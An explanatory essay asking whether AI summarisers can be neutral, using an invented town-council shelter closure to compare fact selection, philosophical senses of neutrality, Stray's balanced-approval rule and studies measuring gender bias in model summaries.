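# Can AI Systems That Summarise and Interpret Be Neutral?

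## How an AI system summarises and interprets a text

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write, summarise and answer questions. Language models run chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and write the short answers that search engines now place above their links. People use these systems to condense long documents, explain difficult texts and answer disputed questions. All of these tasks involve leaving some things out and finding words for the rest. People have long asked whether editors, translators and historians can do such work neutrally, a word with several senses, and they now ask the same about software.

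Many people read AI summaries without opening the sources, so they cannot notice what the summaries leave out. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey across nine countries in which 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in the past week. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, in six countries, only a third of people said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on links to other websites less often than users who did not.

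### A council vote in eight facts

Suppose that a newspaper reports on a council meeting in the invented town of Eastmere. The report is accurate and contains eight facts:

1. The council voted 5 to 4 to close the Dock Street night shelter at the end of March.
2. The shelter has 40 beds, and people filled 38 of them on an average night last winter.
3. The building failed its last two fire inspections.
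4. Repairs would cost £900,000.
5. The council will pay for 25 rooms in a former hotel, which opens in June.
6. The nearest other shelter is 14 miles away.
7. Eleven residents spoke against the closure at the meeting, and two spoke for it.
8. After the vote the council leader said, "We have carried that building long enough."

A summary with room for three of the eight facts can use any of 56 selections. There are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways to pick three facts in order, and each set of three can be picked in six orders, which gives 336 ÷ 6 = 56. If the summary must include the vote, two places remain for the other seven facts, and the number of selections falls to 21. A slightly longer summary leaves at least as many selections as the original 56. There are 70 ways to choose four facts and 56 ways to choose five, since keeping five is the same as dropping three. These figures don't include the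 different ways of wording each fact.

Here are two summaries, each of which uses the vote and two other facts.

Summary A: "Eastmere council has voted to close the Dock Street night shelter, which failed its last two fire inspections. The council will pay for 25 rooms in a former hotel."

Summary B: "Eastmere council has voted 5 to 4 to close the Dock Street night shelter, where people filled 38 of the 40 beds on an average night last winter. The nearest other shelter is 14 miles away."

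Neither summary contains a sentence that is false when checked against the newspaper report. Yet a reader of Summary A will probably picture a council moving people out of a dangerous building and into better rooms, while a reader of Summary B will picture a divided council turning people out of a shelter they need. Most of the difference comes from which facts each summary includes, but wording adds to it even where they share a fact, because only Summary B gives the vote count. Summary A also mentions the hotel without its opening date, so the reader cannot work out that the shelter will have been shut for two months when the hotel opens.

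### How the program writes

Someone pastes the Eastmere report into a chat window and types "Summarise this in two sentences". *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how the software produces an answer. The software joins the request, the report and any standing instructions into one long text. It cuts that text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network, a large set of simple, connected calculating units whose settings come from training, converts those numbers into a probability for every token that could follow. In the textbook's example, the token after "So long and thanks for" has a probability of 0.44 of being "all" and 0.33 of being "the". The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a special token that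 marks the end of the answer.

After "Eastmere council has voted", for example, the next word might be "to", "by" or "narrowly", and the word the program picks changes what is likely to follow. The procedure doesn't require the program to list and rank the eight facts in a separate stage. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, but they produce it through the same token-by-token process.

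Because the program need not take the most probable token every time, it can word summaries of the same report differently, but their content varies much less. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The researchers asked each model to summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and recorded which questions about a document a reader could still answer from each summary. They assumed that a model under a tight limit would omit the least important material first. Each model's order of priority was almost the same from one run to the next. With reports of clinical trials, the illness under study appeared even in ten-word summaries, while the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more, although three physicians had all given the significant results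 the top mark for importance.

Across all the documents, the correlation between the models' priorities and the experts' averaged only 0.24, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is partly because the experts did not always agree with one another. Their agreement was fairly high for meeting transcripts (0.60) but very low for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers (0.16). The experts were also rating what they thought important, and summaries they wrote themselves might not have followed those ratings. However, the match between models and experts was weak even for the documents on which the experts agreed more. When the researchers asked the models to rate the importance of the questions directly, the ratings were also a poor guide to what the same models put in their summaries.

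### Copying, rewriting and going beyond the text

Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, define summarising as distilling the most important information from a source for a particular user and task. Which information is most important therefore depends on who will use the summary and for what. A fire officer and a person who sleeps at Dock Street need different facts from the Eastmere report, and neither would be mistaken about what is important.

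An extractive summary copies sentences from the source. The program in effect marks each sentence 1 or 0 and prints those marked 1. An abstractive summary, the kind chat systems normally produce, is written in new words. Zhang and colleagues show both kinds for a news article about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a 400-foot observation wheel in Florida while it turned. The extractive version copies three sentences about the wheel and earlier walks. The abstractive version covers much the same ground more smoothly and adds that Wallenda did not expect to stay up for the full turn. A human-written summary that came with the article does not mention the wheel, but it includes the death of Wallenda's great-grandfather in a tightrope walk, which both other versions omit.

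Copying rules out invented statements, a known fault of abstractive systems, but the program must still choose which facts to include. An extractive program that copied facts 1, 3 and 5 from the Eastmere report would restore the count of votes and the June opening to Summary A, but its readers would still not learn about the full beds or the 14 miles.

Many people also use chatbots for tasks other than summarising, such as explaining news in simpler terms or evaluating sources, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Some of these requests call for context, meaning facts from outside the source. An answer about Dock Street might include Eastmere's rents, or what happened when another town closed its shelter. The system is then choosing from more facts than anyone could count, instead of from eight. Human summarisers add context too. The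 one who wrote about Wallenda gave the year of the great-grandfather's death, which is not in the article.

Inferring what a writer or speaker meant is another operation. When the council leader said "We have carried that building long enough", the complaint may have been about the cost of upkeep, the danger of fire, or the people who sleep there. The report does not make clear which. A summary in which the leader "blamed rising costs" adopts one reading, and a reader who sees only the summary will take that reading for a fact. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model turned a Black interviewee's account of having had few good encounters with white people into "hatred for white people". An interpretive stance is a choice about what a text means, or what matters in it, that the text alone does not settle. Picking three facts out of eight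 and explaining the leader's remark both involve such a stance, though the second is easier to recognise as interpretation.

### Where people's choices enter

People influence most of the process that sets the probabilities behind a summary. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Hermeneutics* that people choose the data a system learns from, set the goals of its training, adjust its behaviour through feedback and write prompts to draw out certain kinds of response. For a summariser that the public uses, people make these choices in roughly the following order.

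Developers first choose the training text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that open models learn mainly from snapshots of the whole web, along with more carefully selected material such as Wikipedia and books. Authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of this text, which skews what the models write towards their perspectives and topics. Developers also filter the text, and the filters make mistakes. For instance, programs that screen for abusive language often flag harmless writing in African American English.

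After this stage, a model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and then on judgements about which of two responses is better. They also train it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A summary of the Eastmere report cannot be checked against a correct answer, so how the model writes one depends more on the judgements.

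An early project at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, shows how such judgements work. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to make almost 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one model to predict which summary the raters would prefer, then trained another to write summaries that the first scored highly. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times the size without this training.

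The raters' written instructions defined a good summary as one that captures the essence of the original and is clear, accurate, true to the purpose of the post, concise and similar in style. Qualities earlier in the list were to count for more, so essence ranked above accuracy, but there was no fixed rule for weighing one against another. In one post the researchers picked out as a hard case, a woman without a mother in her life dreaded breaking down while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The researchers themselves agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. A model trained on these ratings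 learns in part from people's decisions about how to resolve such cases.

Developers also write general rules for how their models should behave, such as when to refuse a request or how to handle a disputed question. These rules can guide both the training examples and the ratings.

Once the model is in use, the operator (the company or public body that offers it to users) can add its own instructions. These go into a system prompt, a text that is, in Jurafsky and Martin's phrase, "silently prepended" to whatever the user types. The system prompt for Anthropic's model Claude runs to thousands of tokens. If Eastmere council put a summariser on its website and told it always to mention what the council is doing to help, residents would tend to get something like Summary A, and they would not see the instruction.

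Many systems also search for sources before they answer, and commercial arrangements affect what they find. The British think tank IPPR (2026) found the BBC missing entirely from the answers of ChatGPT and Gemini. It reported that AI tools pay some outlets for their content and give them priority, use the content of others for free, and leave out those that block access. If the council's press release is the only account of the Eastmere vote that a system can access, much of the selection has happened before the model starts writing.

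The user's request comes last. Researchers call a summary that answers a specific question "query-focused". "What is wrong with the Dock Street building?" will rightly bring out different facts from "Where will people sleep in April?" A user who writes only "Summarise this" hasn't specified a purpose. The program could ask what the reader wants to know, but Jurafsky and Martin report that language models tend to avoid asking clarifying questions and so make incorrect assumptions about what their users want.

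## What neutrality can mean

Someone who calls a summary neutral may mean the writer's reasons, the writer's method, the summary's effect on readers, or readers' opinion of it. Political philosophers worked out most of these senses while arguing about the state, which many liberals think should not take sides between its citizens' religions and ideas of a good life. John Rawls, who drew several of the distinctions, wrote in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that public reason, his standard for how officials should justify political decisions, does not apply to "media of any kind". Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that abstract principles of neutrality do carry over to private companies that develop AI. Whether or not they do, Rawls's distinctions are useful for judging a summariser, but they don't show that it has a duty to be neutral.

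### Aim, procedure, effect and acceptance

Neutrality of aim means not acting with the intention of favouring a side. Fisher and colleagues quote Rawls's version, in which the state is "not to do anything intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine (a whole outlook on life, such as a religion) over another. Because only intentions count, a law can pass this test and still leave one religion with fewer followers. Intentions are also hard for outsiders to check. For a language model, the relevant intentions are those of the people who trained it, wrote its instructions or typed the request, and these people may want different things.

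Neutrality of procedure means applying the same rule to every side, as a coin toss does. Rawls had a stricter version, in which people must be able to justify the procedure without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. He did not think his own theory of justice met this condition, because it rests on substantive ideas about society and persons. The stricter version matters because a rule can treat every case alike and still favour someone. A newspaper that always printed the government's reply last, for instance, would be consistent but would favour the government by giving it the last word.

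Neutrality of effect, which means that no side gains an advantage, was the main concern of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes Raz's definitions. People show "principled neutrality" when they could affect the parties' fortunes, help or hinder them equally, and do so because the effect is equal. This combines effect with aim, whereas Raz's "by-product neutrality" requires only the equal effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect impracticable for a state, since some ways of life will lose followers under any constitution. For example, a religion that can survive only by using the state to suppress its rivals will fade in a tolerant society.

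Measuring an effect also requires a baseline. Raz's example was Uruguay, which had no ties with either side during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have sold both countries a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay harmed the country that lacked it by doing nothing. But on the ordinary understanding of neutrality, Uruguay would have stopped being neutral if it had started to sell. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that each side goes to war with reasonable expectations about who will supply it, and that these expectations provide the baseline. Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations can differ even in the same circumstances.

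Raz also distinguished between comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to a conflict, and narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of the conflict. A country that keeps selling food to one side but sells weapons to neither is narrowly neutral. A summariser is also narrowly neutral if it drafts a council's notices about bin collections but treats both sides alike when it summarises the council's disputes.

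Fisher and colleagues take their main idea from Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They argue that developers can come closer to neutrality even if they can't fully achieve it. Yet Iwasa reports that Raz thought we could not even approximate neutrality. The two readings are compatible if they concern different situations. Iwasa is discussing a state that tries to be neutral among all its citizens' ideas of the good, where people don't agree on who the parties are or what the baseline is. Once both are fixed, it makes sense to say that one act favoured a side more than another act did.

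Neutrality of acceptance means that all sides find the result fair. It depends on what the parties think, so an unchanged text can lose it if the dispute grows more bitter. It is also hard to achieve. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views on an issue see even balanced coverage as biased against them.

The "view from nowhere", the title of a 1986 book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is a different kind of neutrality because it doesn't concern sides. For Nagel, a view becomes more objective as it depends less on the position and make-up of the person who holds it, but nobody can escape having a position entirely. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) finds the same ideal in a 1949 manual for CIA analysts, which described the objective situation as the one known to "some hypothetical omniscient Being".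 Even a being that knew everything about the town, including all eight facts in the Eastmere report, would need to know what a summary was for before it could pick three of those facts.

### The council summaries under each sense

Summary A of the Eastmere report mentioned the failed fire inspections and the hotel rooms. Summary B mentioned the close vote, the nearly full beds and the 14 miles to the next shelter. A third summary comes from a program with a simple rule, which is to keep the first three facts of any report:

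Summary C: "Eastmere council has voted 5 to 4 to close the Dock Street night shelter at the end of March. People filled 38 of its 40 beds on an average night last winter, and the building failed its last two fire inspections."

Suppose Summary A comes from the council's website, where staff have told the software to mention what the council is doing to help, because they want residents to support the closure. Summary B is a chatbot's answer to a man who sleeps at Dock Street, who asked how the vote went, how full the shelter is and how far away the next one is.

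Suppose also that researchers show the texts to different groups of residents. Before reading anything, 50% of residents support the closure. Afterwards, support is 58% among those who read Summary A, 43% among those who read Summary B, 50% among those who read Summary C and 44% among those who read the full newspaper report. The researchers then ask people on each side whether the summary they read was fair to their view.

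| Sense | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Fails: staff wanted to win support | Passes: he wanted somewhere to sleep | Passes |
| Procedure | Same rule for every story, but the rule favours the council | No general rule, only an answer to one request | Same rule for every story |
| Effect, compared with views before reading | +8 points for closure | −7 points | 0 |
| Effect, compared with the full report | +14 points | −1 point | +6 points |
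| Supporters / opponents of closure who call it fair | 80% / 40% | 38% / 81% | 62% / 61% |

Summary C does well on most rows, but its readers end up more supportive of the closure than they would be after reading the full report. Summary C omits the distance to the next shelter and the two months before the hotel opens. Most supporters of the closure think Summary B is unfair, yet its readers end up with almost exactly the same views as they would after reading the full report. Which summary is more neutral in effect depends on the baseline, and the survey results can't be used to choose the baseline.

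The row for aim could also change while the texts stayed the same. Summary A would pass on aim if a volunteer had written the same words to tell people at the shelter why they would have to move and where the new rooms would be. None of the three summaries is free of a point of view. Even the mechanical rule behind Summary C depends on a reporter's decision about which facts to put first.

### Accuracy, objectivity, balance, silence and moderation

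All three summaries are accurate, so accuracy and neutrality must differ. Besides omission, Stray lists ways to mislead people with true statements, such as picking unrepresentative examples and casting doubt on sources' credibility. Stray adds that even very biased media outlets rarely lie outright.

In one common sense, a claim is objective if it is true whatever anyone thinks about it. The failed fire inspections are an objective fact, and they help the case for closure. A surveyor who examined the building with an open mind and concluded it had to close would also be objective, but the report would not be neutral in effect. According to Stray, journalists adopted objectivity in the early twentieth century because they wanted to meet scientific standards and because appealing to all sides was good business. Stray considers the idea too incoherent and incomplete to train a machine on, since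 it does not settle which facts matter most.

Balance concerns how much room a text gives each side, and there is more than one way to measure it. Suppose that at a meeting about a closure, eleven residents speak against it and two speak for it. A report that quotes one resident from each side gives the two positions equal room, while a report that quotes all thirteen gives each speaker equal room. Readers would get quite different impressions of the meeting from the two reports.

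Silence can favour a side as well. Raz borrowed an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, which Iwasa retells. Two children ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz concluded that acting neutrally is not always acting fairly. A chatbot that refused to discuss Dock Street would be in the father's position, because the council has already won its vote and the closure will go ahead if nobody does anything. A refusal could also keep members of a minority from learning their rights, as Fisher and colleagues mention.

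Moderation isn't neutral either. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) points out that moderate opinions are political positions like any others. In Eastmere, a moderate might want to keep the shelter open until the hotel is ready in June. That proposal disappoints people who want the building shut now and people who want it repaired and kept. Iwasa gives a numerical example. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, a state that provides 1 is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, the same policy satisfies that person completely and the others much less.

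### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have used a working definition of neutrality since the encyclopedia's early days. Under their "neutral point of view" policy, an article should present all the significant views that reliable sources have published, and give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, not its popularity with the general public. If 18 of 20 reliable sources on a subject take one view and two take another, the second view would get about 100 words of a 1,000-word account, rather than the 500 it would get if space were divided equally. In practice, editors judge proportion roughly, and they also have to consider wording and placement. They may leave out a view that hardly any reliable source supports, so a general article about the Earth doesn't need to discuss whether it is flat.

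This is mainly neutrality of procedure, since editors follow the same rule on every subject. It would not satisfy Rawls's stricter version, because editors must judge which sources are reliable, and people on different sides of a dispute often trust different ones. But the editors also aim for acceptance. Stray quotes a passage that treats fairness as a practical question of whether "all the major participants" can agree that an article presents their views accurately, and as completely as the context permits. They can agree on this while still disagreeing about the subject.

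The two standards can conflict. A group with many members but few reliable sources will get little space and may never accept the article as fair. In Eastmere, an editor writing about the building's safety would rely on the fire inspectors and give little space to the residents' opinions on it, even though eleven of the thirteen speakers opposed the closure.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way for developers to measure acceptance. Researchers would take several answers to a controversial question and ask people on each side whether each answer fairly includes their view, given that it may include others. The best answer is the one that the same percentage of people on each side call fair, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray calls it the answer of "maximum equal approval".

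Eighty percent of supporters and 40% of opponents call Summary A fair, compared with 62% and 61% for Summary C. If only 30% of each side called a Summary D fair, "The council met and discussed the Dock Street shelter", it would be the only one of the three with exactly equal approval. Selecting a summary by equal approval alone would therefore favour a text that most people on both sides don't call fair.

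*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition that avoids this result. It first excludes any answer for which another answer gets higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. It then selects the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

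The first step eliminates Summary D, because Summaries A and C both score higher than it with supporters and with opponents. A and C both remain, since A scores higher with supporters and C with opponents. The gap between the two sides' scores is 40 points for A and 1 point for C, so the rule selects C. Comparing the summaries by the ratio of their two scores, or by the lower score, also selects C.

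Maximum equal approval gives a small side the same weight as a large one, whereas a simple majority count favours the summary that more people call fair. If 70% of Eastmere's residents supported the closure, a majority count would favour Summary A, which 68% of the whole town would call fair (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40), against just under 62% for Summary C. Maximum equal approval can also require a large loss of approval on one side. Between an answer with scores of 90% and 60% and one with 61% on both sides, the rule selects the second, although one side loses 29 points and the other gains one.

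Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American policy disputes, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, collected eight AI answers to each, and had 7,434 people rate four answers each. They mainly measured agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", converted to a score from 0 to 1. The results are therefore average scores, whereas Stray had first proposed using percentages of people. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The most successful kind gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. It averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. The rule selected it on 60% of the issues.

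People approved somewhat more, at around 0.75, of answers that argued only for their own side. The difference was larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval of answers about abortion, for example, fell by 26% when the answer included both sides. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there were no other perspectives to consider.

However, when the researchers asked whether an answer was fair, the scores for one-sided and balanced answers differed by 2% or less on average. People apparently found an answer that argued only for their side about as fair as one that included their opponents' views. Readers may not notice that a text is one-sided when it favours them, which is a good reason to survey people on both sides.

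### Who counts as a side

Researchers must decide whom to ask before they can run the survey. Stray proposes counting each group with a major position in a dispute as a side, where a position is major if many people hold it or perhaps if it affects many people. In practice, researchers might be able to survey only three to five groups. A campaign could exploit the rule by making its position look more popular than it is, for example by planting text where developers will collect it as training data.

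For their test, Stray and colleagues wrote one survey question for each issue, such as "Should abortion be legal?", and divided people by their answers. The resulting groups often differed from the usual political camps. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty, for instance, had little to do with whether someone was generally liberal or conservative.

They also suggest a more systematic method for the future. If an answer has room for k positions and the population is n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should have its view represented. Suppose Eastmere has 12,000 adults and an answer has room for three positions. A group would need 4,000 members. The 40 or so people who sleep at Dock Street could never qualify, although they have the most to lose. They might be content to let the shelter's other defenders speak for them, or they might have different concerns, such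 as whether the hotel will let them in. Researchers who wanted to include these people's view would have to make an exception before the survey began.

Some critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal parties alike preserves the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives small groups more weight than their numbers alone would, though this helps only groups that the researchers have recognised as sides. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other to different sources, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. Stray and colleagues accept that equal approval may not always be the right measure.

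### When one side is wrong on the facts

Suppose a rumour spreads in Eastmere that the building passed its fire inspections, and many opponents of the closure believe it. A summary that plainly reports the failures gets 80% approval from supporters and 40% from opponents. Another says that the building's condition is disputed, and gets 62% and 61%. Maximum equal approval favours the second summary, even though the inspection records show that the rumour is false. An editor following Wikipedia's policy would keep the plain statement that the building failed.

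Stray expects people's own standards to prevent much of this. If supporters of the closure care about evidence, they will mark down a summary that obscures the inspection results, and its score will fall below 62%. That is plausible where the informed side is paying attention, but it depends on what people know and how strict they are. In Stray's view, an AI system would not normally need to debate whether the Earth is flat each time someone asked about its shape. If a user believes it is flat, Stray would have the system include the best arguments for that belief, in the hope that the user would find the arguments for a round Earth more convincing.

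Stray's June 2025 research plan, *Politically Neutral AI*, proposed testing factual questions with widely agreed answers as well as questions of value. The 2026 study covered only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues predict that the rule will push AI models towards factual answers, because people object to misleading arguments, but they leave testing this to future work.

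They also argue that most real controversies mix facts with values, and the Eastmere dispute does. Inspection records can show whether the building failed, but not whether 40 beds are worth £900,000 in repairs. A summariser could report the inspections plainly and look for equal approval only on whether the beds are worth the money. Someone would first have to separate the factual questions from the value questions, and the two sides may not agree on which questions are which.

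## What bias means, and when a point of view is wanted

A resident of Eastmere who reads Summary A, which mentions the failed fire inspections and new hotel rooms, may call it biased. The resident could mean that it leaves readers more in favour of closure than the full newspaper report does, that it gives the council's case more space than the opponents' case, or that it omits what a person who sleeps at Dock Street most needs to know. A summary could deserve one of these complaints without deserving the others.

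Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" for any deviation from a standard, so a charge of bias is incomplete without a named standard. In one of their examples, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States at the time. Both professions are biased relative to the make-up of the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on why the shares differ and what they ought to be, neither of which can be determined from the percentages. The standard can also change with the purpose. A self-driving car that learned only from Pittsburgh's roads might be unbiased for use in Pittsburgh but considerably biased for use across the whole country.

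### Statistical bias and the assumptions a learner needs

In statistics, the bias of a forecasting method is its average forecast minus the true value. Suppose Eastmere will need 38 beds on an average night next winter. One method's forecasts average 38, with a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from that average) of 4. Another method's forecasts average 40, with a standard deviation of 2. Statisticians often compare methods by their average squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared. The unbiased method scores 0 + 16 = 16 and the biased one scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the council would usually do better with the biased method. Danks and London point out that developers often deliberately choose biased methods for this reason, especially when they have little data.

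Bias has a further sense in machine learning. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a program can't learn from examples without a bias, meaning a preference that the examples don't supply. Suppose an editor has decided whether to include each of ten facts in a summary, and a program must decide about an eleventh. If the program considers every possible rule, then for each rule that fits the editor's decisions and includes the eleventh fact, another fits them and leaves it out. The program can decide only by preferring some rules to others, such as simple ones to complicated ones. Without such a preference, it could repeat the editor's ten decisions but could never summarise a new report.

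Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some assumptions, but not that it needs any particular ones. A developer can't use the argument to excuse a model that plays down women's illnesses, because a model with different assumptions could also learn to summarise.

### Unfair bias and its sources

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used "bias" more narrowly, to refer to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". A single mistake is not bias in this sense, nor is a consistent but fair difference in treatment.

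They distinguished three kinds, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes in its 2026 entry on algorithmic bias. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices. If local newspapers quote councillors far more often than people who sleep in shelters, a summariser that learns from them may do the same. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, such as a limit on how much text a program can read. If the limit cuts off the end of long reports, and reporters usually put residents' comments there, the summaries will leave those comments out. Emergent bias arises in use. A summariser that puts the most dramatic event first may suit news readers, but it could give a distorted picture of someone's life if a housing charity started using it on case notes.

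Danks and London divide the sources of bias differently, into training data, the information an algorithm uses, the way it processes that information, its transfer to a new setting, and the interpretation of its output. Interpretation matters particularly for summaries. Someone who took Summary A for a full account of the arguments at the meeting would be misled, even though every sentence in it is true.

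Two standards of fairness can conflict. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) discusses COMPAS, software that many American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores were almost as predictive for Black men as for white men, yet it produced many more false alarms about Black defendants. To see how this can happen, suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The software flags 60 people in the first group, of whom 45 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 15 reoffend. In both groups, 75% of the people flagged reoffend. But among people who do not reoffend, the software wrongly flags 30% of the first group (15 of 50) and about 6% of the second (5 of 80).

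A developer who looked at how often COMPAS's flags are right would find no bias, but a defendant who looked at its false alarms would find a lot. Edenberg and Wood also question the data behind the scores, because Black men are more likely to live in heavily policed neighbourhoods and so the police rearrest them more often.

### Justice as the standard

Danks and London consider a bare accusation of bias "uninformative" because the word covers so much. They also think some biases are worth having. For example, the developers of a program that allocates healthcare might train it on data showing how care ought to be distributed. The program would then deviate from a statistical standard to meet a moral one.

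Edenberg and Wood agree that people should say exactly what has gone wrong, but they object to making "bias" a neutral word. Members of the public who demand an end to algorithmic bias usually mean racism, sexism and other long-standing prejudices. If "bias" means any deviation from any standard, nobody can eliminate it. People who resist change can then treat the demand as a technical misunderstanding, as if the public wanted "round squares".

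Edenberg and Wood illustrate the danger with Lensa, a photo app that in 2022 added a feature for turning selfies into artistic portraits. One reporter, an Asian woman, got topless and sexualised pictures of herself, while her male colleagues appeared as astronauts and warriors. Prisma Labs, the app's maker, explained that the underlying image model had learned from unfiltered internet content and so reflected human biases. Edenberg and Wood accept that the images came from the training data, but they reply that people had chosen to use unfiltered content and that the results were predictable. The company's explanation drew attention away from its own responsibility.

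They would judge such systems by whether they are just. They recognise that people disagree about justice too, and that a company could use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. They answer with Rawls's view that any reasonable theory of justice must condemn racial discrimination and religious intolerance, so people can act on clear cases while still arguing about the rest. This works well for Lensa but helps less with the Eastmere report, because people who all oppose discrimination can still disagree about whether a three-fact summary should mention the repair bill or the 14 miles to the next shelter.

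### When nothing outside the text supplies a standard

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that the idea of bias works for systems that make decisions but not for language models in general use. When a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the law provides an outside standard by listing characteristics that the bank may not consider, and an auditor can check whether they affected the decision. When a model writes a story or a commentary, they argue, there is no decision to audit, no alternative output to compare it with and no protected characteristic to test. Readers may also value writing for its distinctive voice, in which case its distance from neutral prose is not a defect.

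Murray-Rust and colleagues say that people who call a system biased often don't say what standard they are using. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson, which found that 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it. Murray-Rust and colleagues also think the word "biased" implies an unbiased version of the text, which they say does not exist.

The problem can affect decision-making systems as well. A website that requires real names must decide what counts as one, and there is no universal standard for it to follow or break. On one view, the website is taking a position on what real names are. On this view, people should ask where a text is "spoken from" instead of whether it is biased, and a language model's position can be traced through layers from its training data to its conversation with the user.

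Murray-Rust and colleagues concede that researchers can measure bias in limited situations, such as when a model fills in pronouns in a template. Summarising offers more opportunities to measure it than open-ended writing does, because a summary can be compared with its source. If Summary A had reported that the building passed its inspections, a reader could have checked that claim against the newspaper report. The user's purpose can also provide a standard. Someone who asks where people will sleep in April has good reason to complain if the answer omits the hotel's opening date. Murray-Rust and colleagues' argument is strongest where a user has typed only "Summarise this" and the software must choose between accurate facts. Neither the request nor the report determines which of the 21 three-fact selections that include the vote is unbiased.

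### Two notes that differ only in sex

Researchers can test even the selection of facts if they can name something that should make no difference to it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took social workers' notes about older people in London and made a second version of each in which only the person's sex had changed. Language models then summarised both versions of 617 notes. The standard was counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues had defined for predictions about individuals. It requires a system's output to be the same in the actual world as in a world where the person's circumstances are identical except for a characteristic such as sex. In symbols:

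P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a, X = x)

Here A is the person's sex, a is the recorded value and a′ is the swapped value. X is everything else in the record, and Ŷ is the output. Under this equation, each possible output y must be equally probable whichever sex the system is given.

This is easy to check when the output is an insurance premium, but summaries vary in wording, so Rickman compared their tone, their topics and how often they used particular words. Rickman dropped one of three programs for scoring tone because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes, before any model had summarised them.

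Google's Gemma mentioned men's health problems more often and more directly than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of the measures. Generated text can therefore be judged against an outside standard, and a model can meet it, at least as far as these measures could detect.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) applies the same standard to emergency triage, in which hospital staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. Its main test changes the patient's sex and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies. Another test changes the name to another from the same group, such as from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", which helps separate the effect of the patient's sex from the effect of simply changing the name.

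The test that works for triage decisions also works for written care summaries. In Rickman's case it works because care services go to people according to their need, and care managers form impressions of that need from the notes they read. The standard comes from how the summary is used, whatever the model was built for. Murray-Rust and colleagues are right that a general-purpose model has no built-in standard, but the people who use it for a particular task often supply one.

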